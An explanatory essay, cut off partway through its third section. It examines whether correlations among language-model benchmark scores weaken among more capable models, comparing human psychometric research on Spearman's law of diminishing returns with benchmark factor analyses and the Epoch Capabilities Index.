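# Do correlations among AI capabilities weaken as models grow more capable?

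## General factors and what it would mean for them to weaken

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, using schoolchildren's results in subjects as different as classics and music. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to all of them. In 1927 he added that these correlations seemed weaker among more able people. Psychologists call this ability differentiation, or Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

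Something similar holds for large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers and outside researchers score these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other fields. A model that scores high on one benchmark usually scores high on others. If this pattern weakens as models grow more capable, a few benchmark results will be a poorer guide to how well a strong model does on other tasks. Testing whether it weakens requires some statistics and a decision about what "more capable" means.

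### Correlation and the one-factor model

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together across a group of test-takers. To calculate the usual version, Pearson's, a researcher standardises each score by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The researcher then multiplies each test-taker's two standardised scores together and averages the products. The result ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relation.

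A set of tests forms a positive manifold when every pair correlates positively. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the term to language models and counts only pairs of benchmarks where at least five models have scores on both. Spearman's table had six measures, and their fifteen pairwise correlations ranged from 0.40, between pitch discrimination and music, to 0.83, between classics and French.

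The simplest account of such a table is the one-factor model:

score = loading × general ability + residual

General ability here is an unobserved quantity that varies between test takers. Each test has a loading, which measures how strongly that test is related to the general factor. The residual is everything else that affected the score, including skills specific to that test and measurement error. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out the same equation for benchmark questions, with AI models as the test takers. It also describes a rival model in which each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability.

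When scores are standardised, a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. *Factor Analysis*, a methods guide for medical educators, uses the same definition. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. If a test has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, the factor explains 64% of its variance, and the other 36% is residual.

If the residuals of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Spearman's numbers roughly fit this pattern. French has a loading of 0.88 and mathematics 0.75, so the predicted correlation is 0.66, and the table shows 0.67. For classics and music, the predicted correlation is 0.62 and the observed one is 0.63. The fit is looser for English and mathematics (0.60 predicted, 0.64 observed).

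A weaker general factor, lower loadings and lower correlations are three descriptions of the same change. If every loading in a set of tests fell from 0.9 to 0.8, every correlation would fall from 0.81 to 0.64, and each test's residual variance would rise from 19% to 36%.

All of these quantities describe a group. A single person or model has a score on the general factor, but the correlations are computed across a group, so only a group can have a strong or weak general factor. A weaker factor does not imply worse performance. Every model in one group could beat every model in another on every benchmark, even if scores on different benchmarks were less correlated within the better group.

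### Components, factors and how many to keep

Researchers extract a general factor mainly with principal component analysis or factor analysis, and the percentages of explained variance from the two methods are not interchangeable.

Principal component analysis begins with the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of tests. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most among the takers. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components, and there are as many components as tests. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. *Tutorial on principal component analysis, with applications in R* (2021) gives an example with three variables, where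 the eigenvalues are 1.74, 0.88 and 0.38, which sum to 3. The first-component share, the percentage of total score variance that the first component captures, is 1.74 divided by 3, or 58%.

Factor analysis uses the one-factor equation, or a version with several factors, and so assumes that part of each score is unique to its test. Analysts usually replace the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation table with estimates of how much variance each test shares with the others. *Dimensionality Reduction in Surrogate Modeling* explains that principal component analysis treats all the variance as common, while factor analysis treats some of it as unique. A first component therefore includes some test-specific variance and noise that a factor leaves out. In Spearman's table, the squared loadings average 0.63, so the general factor explains 63% of the total variance, while the first component captures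 at least 68%.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) summed the squared loadings of twelve tests, which came to 7.87, and divided by twelve to get their headline figure of 65.6%. Some studies instead report the general factor's share of common variance, which has a smaller denominator because it excludes variance unique to each test. If a general factor explains 50% of all the variance in a battery, narrower factors explain 10%, and the remaining 40% is unique, the general factor's share of common variance is 50 out of 60, or 83%. That 83% can't be compared with another study's first-component share to judge which general factor is stronger.

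The word "loading" also needs care, because Krakauer uses it for the benchmarks' weights in the first component, not their correlations with it. The squares of those weights must add up to 1, so if five benchmarks are weighted about equally, each weight is near 0.45 even if every benchmark correlates at 0.95 with the component.

A simple formula connects the first-component share to the average correlation r among K tests:

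first-component share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The formula comes from giving every test the same weight. With the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r, and dividing that by the total variance K gives the share. When all the correlations are equal and positive, no other weights capture more variance, so the formula is exact. When they are unequal, other weights may capture more, so the formula gives a minimum. Stepanov, Herrmann and Guhr (2021) set out both results in *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices*.

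For four tests with an average correlation of 0.90, the share is (1 + 3 × 0.90)/4, or 92.5%. At an average of 0.73, it is 80%. Krakauer reports nearly the same shares, 92% and 80%, for groups of models with these average correlations on four benchmarks. For a group of only four models with an average correlation of 0.43, the formula gives a minimum of 57%, and Krakauer reports 64%.

The same formula can be written as r + (1 − r)/K, which shows that the first component's share is biased upward when there are few tests. Four uncorrelated tests still have a share of 25%. An average correlation of 0.73 produces a share of 80% with four tests but 75% with twelve. The share may therefore fall between two studies only because the second used more benchmarks.

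The first component can also be large without a positive manifold. If four tests form two pairs, with correlations of 1 within each pair and −1 across pairs, one component captures 100% of the variance. Yet that component describes a trade-off, and the average correlation is −0.33. Readers therefore need the signs of the correlations as well as the percentage of variance.

Analysts must separately decide how many components or factors to keep. An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component with a smaller one explains less variance than a single test. This rule keeps too many, because even unrelated scores correlate a little by chance in a finite sample, which pushes the largest eigenvalue of random data above 1. The psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to correct this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size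 as the real data, computes the eigenvalues of each, and finds the level that the largest random eigenvalue exceeds only 5% of the time. The analyst keeps the first real component if its eigenvalue is above that level, then compares the second real eigenvalue with the second random ones in the same way, and so on, stopping at the first component that falls short.

The method gives different numbers of factors for different collections of benchmarks. It supported one factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, and up to three components in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), although the first alone explained almost 70% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac cite a simulation study in which the method gave the wrong number in about a quarter of cases. In their own data,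 it indicated a single factor, which fitted the scores poorly.

Counting factors can miss a decline in the general factor. In the earlier example of four equally correlated tests, when r falls from 0.90 to 0.73, the first eigenvalue drops from 3.70 to 3.19 and each of the other three rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Parallel analysis would keep one factor both times, even though the general factor would have weakened considerably.

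### Language models in the place of people

To apply these methods to AI, researchers build a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then analyze it as they would a table of people's test scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. The arithmetic needs only a table whose rows differ. A general factor among models would therefore describe their scores but leave open whether anything inside the models resembles human intelligence.

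The models in such a table are not like a random sample of people, though. Psychologists can draw individuals at random from a population, but language models descend from one another. Companies build each release to improve on the last, and independent developers publish thousands of slightly altered copies of the same few systems. A hundred such copies carry far less information than a hundred separately trained models, so estimates from a large sample may be less precise than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering algorithm, dropped models no longer on the site, and then discarded models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which left 591. Their results hardly changed between the stricter and looser samples, which is some evidence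 that copies did not distort them. The 591 models are still not independent, since many share ancestors and training data.

Krakauer points out another problem, which comes from pooling models from different years. Later models are generally better than early ones at everything, so a table that spans several years will show high correlations even if models of the same date show much lower ones.

Developers also know the tests in advance and train their models for them, a common practice in AI that publishers of human tests try to prevent. This could raise or lower the correlations. A company that trains for one programming benchmark raises that score and leaves the others unchanged, which adds residual variance and lowers the correlations. If well-funded companies train hard for every popular benchmark and others train for none, the correlations rise.

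### Three meanings of "more capable"

A researcher testing whether the general factor weakens among more capable models has to decide which models count as more capable. There are at least three ways to do this, and they can select different models.

One comparison is between models of about the same date with high general scores and those with low ones. This is the direct counterpart of ability differentiation in people, which *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) describes as lower loadings on g for individuals with more general ability. The comparison can mislead because models picked from the top of the range differ less from one another than the full set does, and this range restriction lowers correlations by itself.

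Another way is to compare later releases with earlier ones. Later models tend to score higher, but many other things also change over time, including training methods and which benchmarks are popular. If correlations were lower among models from 2025 than among those from 2023, the cause might be a new training method that would have lowered them at any level of ability.

The remaining option is to compare sizes within one model family, where the developer has varied the number of parameters but kept most of the design fixed. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model, which Ilić and Gignac cite, compared four sizes, from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters, on 27 benchmarks. Such a series isolates the effect of scale better than any mixed collection can, but four models are too few to estimate a correlation with any confidence, let alone compare two groups of them. Across families, size is only a rough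 guide to ability. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and general score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study of 29 models in which the leading factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count.

Psychologists have had to make a similar distinction between correlations that might weaken at higher levels of ability and correlations that might weaken as children grow up, a pattern called age differentiation. Because older children also score higher, researchers who mix ages in a study can mistake one pattern for the other. *Binet's Error* therefore defines differentiation by ability as a difference among people of the same age. Tucker-Drob (2009), in *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span*, tested for both patterns in 6,273 people aged 4 to 101,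 and Bardach and colleagues argue that the two are conceptually distinct.

Release date, like age, rises with ability and can be confused with it. But a child remains the same test-taker while growing older, whereas a later release is usually a different one, so comparing model generations is closer to comparing children born in different decades. Only a comparison by general score among models from the same period tests Spearman's law as psychologists understand it. A decline in correlations by release date would still matter to anyone trying to predict what the next models can do, but it would be evidence for a different claim.

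Ilić and Gignac report a "Spearman correlation" of 0.62 between parameter count and general score. This is a rank correlation, which Spearman also invented but which is unrelated to his law of diminishing returns. It replaces each value with its position in the ordering before computing r, which helps when a few models are far larger than the rest.

The "diminishing returns" in their abstract refer to size: general scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. The same phrase often describes the shrinking gains from extra computing power. Spearman borrowed the term from economics and illustrated it with a steam engine, which does not go twice as fast on twice the coal, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. But a curve of scores against parameters shows the level of performance, while Spearman's law concerns how strongly different abilities correlate.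 The correlations between benchmarks could weaken or stay the same whether scores level off or keep rising.

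## The evidence in people

### Spearman's energy and engines

The idea that abilities are less correlated among more able people began with a comparison of two small groups of children. Abelson had given the same twelve tests to 78 normal children and to 22 whom Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, called "defective". The correlations between tests averaged 0.466 among the normal children and 0.782 among the other 22. The formula that links the average correlation to the first-component share implies that a first component would explain at least 51% of the variance in the first group and 80% in the second.

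The gap between the two groups was far larger for some pairs of tests. Judging lengths and interpreting pictures correlated at 0.06 among the normal children but at 0.80 among the others. Such extreme values are probably partly noise. A correlation from 22 children can easily be wrong by 0.1 or 0.2, and Spearman also adjusted every figure upward to allow for measurement error. After that adjustment, a test called Absurdities correlated perfectly with five of the other eleven tests, which is hard to believe if they were distinct tasks.

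Spearman found a difference in the same direction when he compared schoolchildren with university students. A completion test correlated with g at 0.88 among the schoolchildren and 0.53 among the university students. For an analogies test, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.71. The groups differed in age as well as ability, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

His explanation treated g as a supply of mental energy and each specific ability as an engine that runs on it. A shortage of energy holds back every engine, so a person's scores are low or high together. When energy is plentiful, more of it adds little, and scores depend mainly on how good each engine is. Taken literally, the comparison with a coal-fired steam engine predicts that test scores rise with g, but less and less steeply. Researchers later turned this prediction into a statistical test.

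Spearman suggested only tentatively that mental processes follow a genuine law of diminishing returns. Universities had already turned away weaker candidates, and he pointed out that such selection lowers correlations by itself.

### The revival in 1989

Interest picked up again after a 1989 study by Detterman and Daniel. As Tucker-Drob describes it, they compared people with intellectual disabilities to college students, and high-school students with low IQs to those with high IQs. The correlations were higher in the lower-scoring groups. They also used the large samples that set the norms for the Wechsler scales, the standard intelligence tests for adults and children, dividing each sample into five groups by ability. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest groups, with IQs below 78, to about 0.4 in the highest, with IQs above 122. In a battery of ten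 tests, that drop would reduce the first-component share from about 73% to about 46%.

The two cut-offs are equally far from the average IQ of 100. If IQ follows a normal curve, scores vary equally within the top and bottom groups, so range restriction should lower the correlations by about the same amount in both and is a poor explanation for the gap between them. The bottom group is unusual, though. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, objected that studies supporting this law tended to compare people with IQs below 78 with everyone else. A difference between people with disabilities and the rest of the population would not show that correlations keep falling from average to high ability.

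### Three ways to test for differentiation

The oldest method, and the easiest to follow, is to split a sample into a low and a high group and compare the correlations. Researchers should not split people by total score, because this creates negative correlations that have nothing to do with ability. If two people have the same total and one does better on vocabulary, that person must do worse on something else. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, avoided this by splitting on a single test and then leaving it out. Their procedure, with four tests per child, had five steps:

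1. Replace each child's score on a test with its rank, and convert the ranks into the values they would have on a normal curve. This gives the low and high halves of each test the same shape.
2. Find the test with the highest loading on the first principal component.
3. Divide the children into two groups at the mean of that test.
4. Drop that test, and run a principal component analysis on the other three in each group separately.
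5. Compare the first-component shares. A larger share in the low group points to differentiation.

Range restriction lowers the correlations in both groups, so the comparison is fair only if both lose about the same amount.

A second method keeps everyone in one group and adds a squared general factor to the one-factor model:

score = a + b × g + c × g² + residual

Here g has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The slope of this curve, b + 2c × g, is how fast the expected score rises with g. If c is negative, the slope gets smaller as g increases, as in Spearman's coal curve.

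Suppose b is 0.8, c is −0.1 and the residual variance is 0.36. The slope is 1.1 at 1.5 standard deviations below the mean (around the 7th percentile) and 0.5 at 1.5 above (around the 93rd). If a group had the usual spread in g and the same slope throughout, the general factor would explain slope² / (slope² + 0.36) of the variance, which is 77% for a slope of 1.1 and 41% for a slope of 0.5. The method uses all the data and needs no cut-off between groups.

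Moderated factor analysis is more flexible, because it lets the loadings, the residual variances or both change with ability. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The analyst first fits an ordinary factor model in which these quantities are the same for everyone, then lets each of them change linearly with a measure of general ability. The analyst then checks whether the fit improves enough to justify the added parameters. Loadings that fall with ability, or residual variances that rise with it, are signs of differentiation.

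The squared-factor method would miss a change in the residuals because it assumes the same residual variance at every level of ability. If the slope stays at 0.8 while the residual variance grows from 0.36 to 0.64, the general factor's share of the variance falls from 64% to 50%, but c is still zero. The two methods overlap on loadings, because a loading that changes with ability can be written as b + c × g, and multiplying this by g gives b × g + c × g², the same expression as before.

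Some researchers also look for negative skew in the general factor, meaning a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Tests for this skew and for rising residual variance often give different results. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, divided data on intelligence tests, reaction times, decathlon results and incomes into 2,469 overlapping subsamples. The two signs appeared together in only about 1.3% of cases, after weighting for sample size, and conditions that made one more likely tended to make the other less likely. A study that requires both signs will therefore rarely find differentiation, which may be one reason newer methods have supported it less consistently than older ones.

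### What split samples show

Deary and colleagues (1996) split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and analysed the seven other tests in the battery. According to Sorjonen and colleagues, the first component explained 36.2% of the variance among high scorers and 43.6% among low scorers. With seven tests, these shares correspond to average correlations of at most 0.26 and 0.34. The gap in variance explained was 6.7 percentage points when the researchers split the children on spatial ability instead, and 5.3 on numerical ability.

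Tucker-Drob reports a smaller gap, about 2 points, for groups that Deary and colleagues constructed to have similar score distributions. If the matching explains why this gap is smaller, most of the 7-point gap came from how scores were spread within the groups. The gap varies widely across later studies that used the matching method. It was about 2 points among 3,430 university applicants and about 12 among 823 Spanish adults. Among 6,359 people who took the Woodcock–Johnson battery, an American set of ability tests, a single factor explained 52% of the variance in the low group and 29% in the high group.

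Arden and Plomin found much less. They studied twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, and randomly split each pair between two samples. The shares below are averages over the two samples.

| Age | Children per sample | Low group | High group | Gap (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 4,700 | 45.8% | 41.7% | 4.1 | in both samples |
| 9 | about 3,100 | 52.9% | 51.1% | 1.8 | in neither |
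| 10 | about 825 | 53.8% | 50.8% | 3.0 | in neither |

The low group had the larger share in all six comparisons, although the paper's title refers to "scant evidence". That pattern fits a small effect better than no effect, but the two samples are not independent, since every child in one has a twin in the other. Sample size also matters in reading the result at age 10. A gap of 3 points was not significant with about 410 children in each group, whereas slightly larger gaps were significant at age 7 with more than 2,300 in each. The significant result came mainly from the girls. In addition, a first component from three tests is a rough measure of general ability.

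Arden and Plomin mention another large study, of Danish military draftees, that did not support the hypothesis. It had two samples of more than 25,000 each, large enough that even a small effect should be visible if the tests measure high and low scorers equally well.

If correlations weaken with ability, general ability should also predict performance outside the test battery less well among more able people. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* (Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues, 2023) examined this for reading. The researchers used the American norm samples for two editions of the Woodcock–Johnson tests and divided schoolchildren by general ability into the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter. As in the split-sample method, they formed the groups using tests they left out of the main analysis.

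General ability had a stronger effect on reading in the bottom quarter, and the cognitive tests together tended to explain more of the variation in reading there. Narrower abilities, such as working memory, mattered relatively more in the middle and top groups. These differences did not appear in every comparison. Hajovsky and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the general component of a medical-school admission test predicted grades better among students with lower general ability. Narrower scores from the same test also predicted better in that group, although they had been expected to predict better among the abler students.

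### What the curves show

The most detailed support for differentiation comes from studies that fit a curve to a whole sample. Tucker-Drob fitted curves for seven broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and processing speed, in separate samples of schoolchildren, college students and other adults. All 21 squared-factor coefficients were negative. Eleven were statistically significant: four among schoolchildren, two among college students and five among the other adults. The model also allowed for age, so the result does not simply reflect older children scoring higher.

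In the schoolchildren, the coefficients imply that an extra standard deviation of general ability (g) goes with a vocabulary and general knowledge score about 14 points higher at the 7th percentile of g, but only about 7 points higher at the 93rd. Across all seven abilities, g explained 20 to 45 percentage points less of the variance at the 93rd percentile than at the 7th, depending on the sample.

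Age had a weaker effect, in the opposite direction to what psychologists had long proposed. Some loadings rose during childhood and fell in adulthood, but most did not change significantly. There was also little sign that ability differentiation got stronger or weaker with age.

Bardach and colleagues applied the squared-factor method to data from 17,979 American children, who took tests up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade. The tests covered mathematics, reading, science, working memory and the ability to switch between rules. Of the 34 coefficients, one for each test at each age, 26 were negative, six could not be distinguished from zero, and two were positive. Both positive coefficients came from the first round of testing.

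The study describes these coefficients as mostly small. They average −0.07, compared with an average loading on g of 0.71. If both are on the same standardised scale, however, a coefficient of −0.07 nearly halves the slope over the range that covers most people, from roughly 0.9 at the 7th percentile of ability to 0.5 at the 93rd.

The main finding of Bardach and colleagues concerned skill specific to each subject, which they captured by giving each subject its own factor, separate from g. The loading of mathematics scores on the mathematics factor rose from about zero at the start of kindergarten to 0.41 in fourth grade, and the loading of working memory on its own factor rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Loadings on g showed no consistent trend over the same years, and the loading for mathematics fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.

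So children's abilities became more specialised while the general factor stayed about as strong as before. This is possible because specific factors can absorb variance that was previously residual. Each subject had only one test, so some of the growth in the specific factors may reflect skill at that test rather than the subject. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the appearance of specialised skills as proof that the general factor has weakened. Showing that requires checking the loadings on the general factor separately.

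The children's specific skills also partly compensated for low general ability (g). In reading, science and rule-switching, task-specific skill affected scores more among children with lower g. The same was true of mathematics from third grade on, but in kindergarten and first grade, mathematical skill helped children with higher g more.

Results for the Wechsler tests conflict. Saklofske, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples*, analysed the norm samples for the children's scale in the United States, Canada and Australia, and for the adult scale in those countries and the Netherlands. They found no evidence that the general factor weakened with ability or age. Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, fitted curves to German Wechsler samples totalling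 4,129 people. They found that the general factor weakened as ability rose at all ages, especially in young adults. Because the tests belong to the same family, the disagreement probably stems more from the statistical method, the edition of the test or the population than from which abilities the tests cover.

### Pooling the studies

Individual results are mixed, so the best evidence on the direction of the effect comes from reviews. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. Correlations between tests, and loadings on g, were lower in more able groups. The effect hardly changed over that period, so it is unlikely to be a product of one generation of tests.

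The same analysis found that correlations rise with age. A study that mixes ages can therefore contain two opposing trends, and a flat result may only mean that they cancelled out. This could explain some of the conflict between earlier studies.

Korneev and colleagues note that only a little more than half of the pooled studies directly confirmed Spearman's hypothesis. They also report that *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults* (Hartung, Doebler and colleagues, 2018) criticized the meta-analysis for leaving out recent studies with newer statistical methods. The omission matters because many of the older studies simply compared groups, and unequal distributions of scores can distort such comparisons. A meta-analysis averages out chance errors, but not a bias that most of its studies share.

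*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) partly answers the criticism, because it included only studies that met a standard for sound methods. It covered 51 studies with 264,300 participants. The results mostly supported differentiation by ability in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice. They did not support the idea that abilities become less correlated as children grow up. Some evidence suggested that correlations rise with age in adolescents, but the effect was negligible.

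The reviews make it more likely than not that correlations are weaker among more able people. The evidence is stronger than when it came only from split samples, because studies that fit curves to carefully scaled scores have found the same pattern. The effect is still not settled, since some large samples have not shown it and statistical artefacts can produce the same pattern.

### How large the human effect is

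Studies agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. When researchers divide a sample into a low and a high group, the general factor typically explains 2 to 12 percentage points more variance in the low group. The Woodcock–Johnson result of 23 points is the highest of those described here. Tucker-Drob's estimates of 20 to 45 points are larger partly because they compare people near the two ends of the range. The average member of the upper half of a normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, a little over half as far out as the 93rd percentile. By rough interpolation, Tucker-Drob's estimates would therefore produce a gap of about 11 to 24 points between two halves of a sample, which is still at the high end of the split-sample results.

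Even the largest of these effects leaves a substantial general factor. In Detterman and Daniel's study, test scores in the most able groups still had an average correlation of about 0.4. If language models followed the human pattern, benchmark scores would correlate less strongly among the most capable models, but still positively. If the correlations fell to zero or became negative, that would be a much bigger change than psychologists have found in people, and would need a different explanation.

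A null result from a collection of 591 language models, the number that Ilić and Gignac analysed, also could not rule out differentiation as strong as it is in people. Bardach and colleagues cite a calculation that a study using the squared-factor method needs at least 1,450 people to have an 80% chance of detecting differentiation by ability. That number depends on the tests and on how strong the effect is, so it is not a fixed threshold for language models. But 591 is well below it, even before allowing for the models' shared ancestry.

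## The case that one general dimension still dominates

Benchmark scores correlate more strongly among language models than test scores do among people. The average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 in people, while large samples of language models usually give averages between 0.7 and 0.85. On the whole, samples from 2026 look similar to those from 2023, which is evidence against the general factor weakening as models improve.

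### The first large samples

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 models on 22 subtests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. Nineteen of the subtests were subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional knowledge. The average correlation between subtests was 0.84, and one factor explained 85.4% of the variance. A second set of 88 models, with scores on ten language tasks from the GLUE leaderboard, gave almost identical results.

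To check whether the factor depended on the choice of subtests, Ilić drew 20 subtests at random, divided them into two sets of ten, and extracted a general factor from each. Over 100 repetitions, the models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. The choice of subtests therefore hardly affected how the models ranked, although nearly all the available subtests came from the same exam.

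That similarity probably inflated the 85%. For most MMLU subjects, the factor explained about 90% or more of the variance. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, it explained only 32%. The leaderboard also contained many near-copies of the same models, and Ilić kept them all.

Ilić and Gignac used a more strictly selected sample of 591 models and a more varied set of twelve tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the total variance. Because both the tests and the selection of models had changed, the drop from 85% is not evidence that the factor weakened between the two studies. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found a lower average correlation of 0.56 among 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

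### Why the correlations are higher than in people

Ilić and Gignac suggest that part of the difference comes from measurement. Random error lowers correlations, and benchmark scores contain little of it. The benchmarks' median reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is not random error, was 0.97. The manual for the adult Wechsler scale reports an average of 0.88 for its subtests, though Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. Tests for people have to be short because people get tired and distracted, whereas the median benchmark in this study had 300 questions. The average correlation among the six benchmarks with 52 questions or fewer was 0.63.

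Dividing the correlation between two equally reliable tests by their reliability estimates what the correlation would be without random error. This standard correction raises the correlation for models from 0.73 to 0.75. For people, it raises 0.45–0.50 to 0.51–0.57 if reliability is 0.88, and to 0.60–0.67 if it is 0.75. Measurement error would then account for between about a sixth and a half of the gap between models and people.

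Another possible reason is that the benchmarks cover a narrower range of abilities. All twelve were broadly verbal, and none tested spatial ability, which is a standard part of human intelligence tests. The fairer comparison is with the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, whose average correlation is 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac point out that this is still below 0.73. But if the verbal subtests have a reliability of only 0.75, the same correction raises their correlations to 0.73–0.80 and the gap disappears, though verbal subtests may be more reliable than that. Even so, the evidence that the general factor is at least as strong in models as in people is much better than the evidence that it is stronger.

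Ilić and Gignac also hesitate to call the factor intelligence, because intelligence tests are meant to present unfamiliar problems and models may have seen similar questions in their training text. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who argued that IBM's Watson had not shown intelligence by beating two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because IBM had built it for that game. On this view, the factor could reflect achievement, meaning how much a model has learned across many subjects. Benchmark scores would still rise and fall together under that interpretation.

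### One scale for every benchmark

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The gap should be much larger if mathematics and coding depended on largely separate abilities.

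Individual correlations in this collection can be very imprecise, because some pairs of benchmarks share only five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about one time in nine. The median over many pairs is steadier, but Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates push correlations up. One set of results runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

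These correlations are the motivation for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number for general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Expected scores level off near 0% for much weaker models and near 100% for much stronger ones, and the slope determines how quickly they rise in between. The paper puts OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 at capabilities of 1.60 and 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, their expected scores would be 31% and 79%.

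Two models can be placed on this scale even if they haven't taken the same tests. Suppose one model took a hard mathematics test and a coding test, and another took the coding test and an easy quiz. Their coding scores show which is more capable, which helps to establish how much harder the mathematics test is than the quiz. A computer applies this logic to all the scores at once, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

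The index's units are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its field. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to its documentation.

The index's equation allows each model only one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, so the index's existence is not evidence that capability has one dimension. The evidence is how well that number reproduces the scores. It explained 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% for those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because Ho and colleagues used the same scores to estimate the capabilities.

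A harder test used time horizons from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance, while the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise explained a median of 62%.

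The largest prediction errors showed some specialisation. Claude models did better than expected on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index on an index based only on mathematics.

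### Samples from 2026

The older studies used models and benchmarks that are now out of date, so this view depends on whether newer samples show the same pattern. Two analyses from 2026 used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on models from many developers.

The factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor that explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, because running ten of them adds little if they all measure much the same thing. It therefore introduces three new tests, adapted from ones that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility.

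Ten models took the new tests, and their average scores correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of Raven's matrices, where the task is to complete a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence for Ilić and Gignac's suspicion that a battery with more visual tests would have a weaker general factor.

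*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the more thorough analysis, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores, and 96 of those had results on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with software tools, such as handling a bank customer's request. The other eight include graduate-level science questions, scientific programming, physics problems modelled on unsolved ones, and following detailed instructions.

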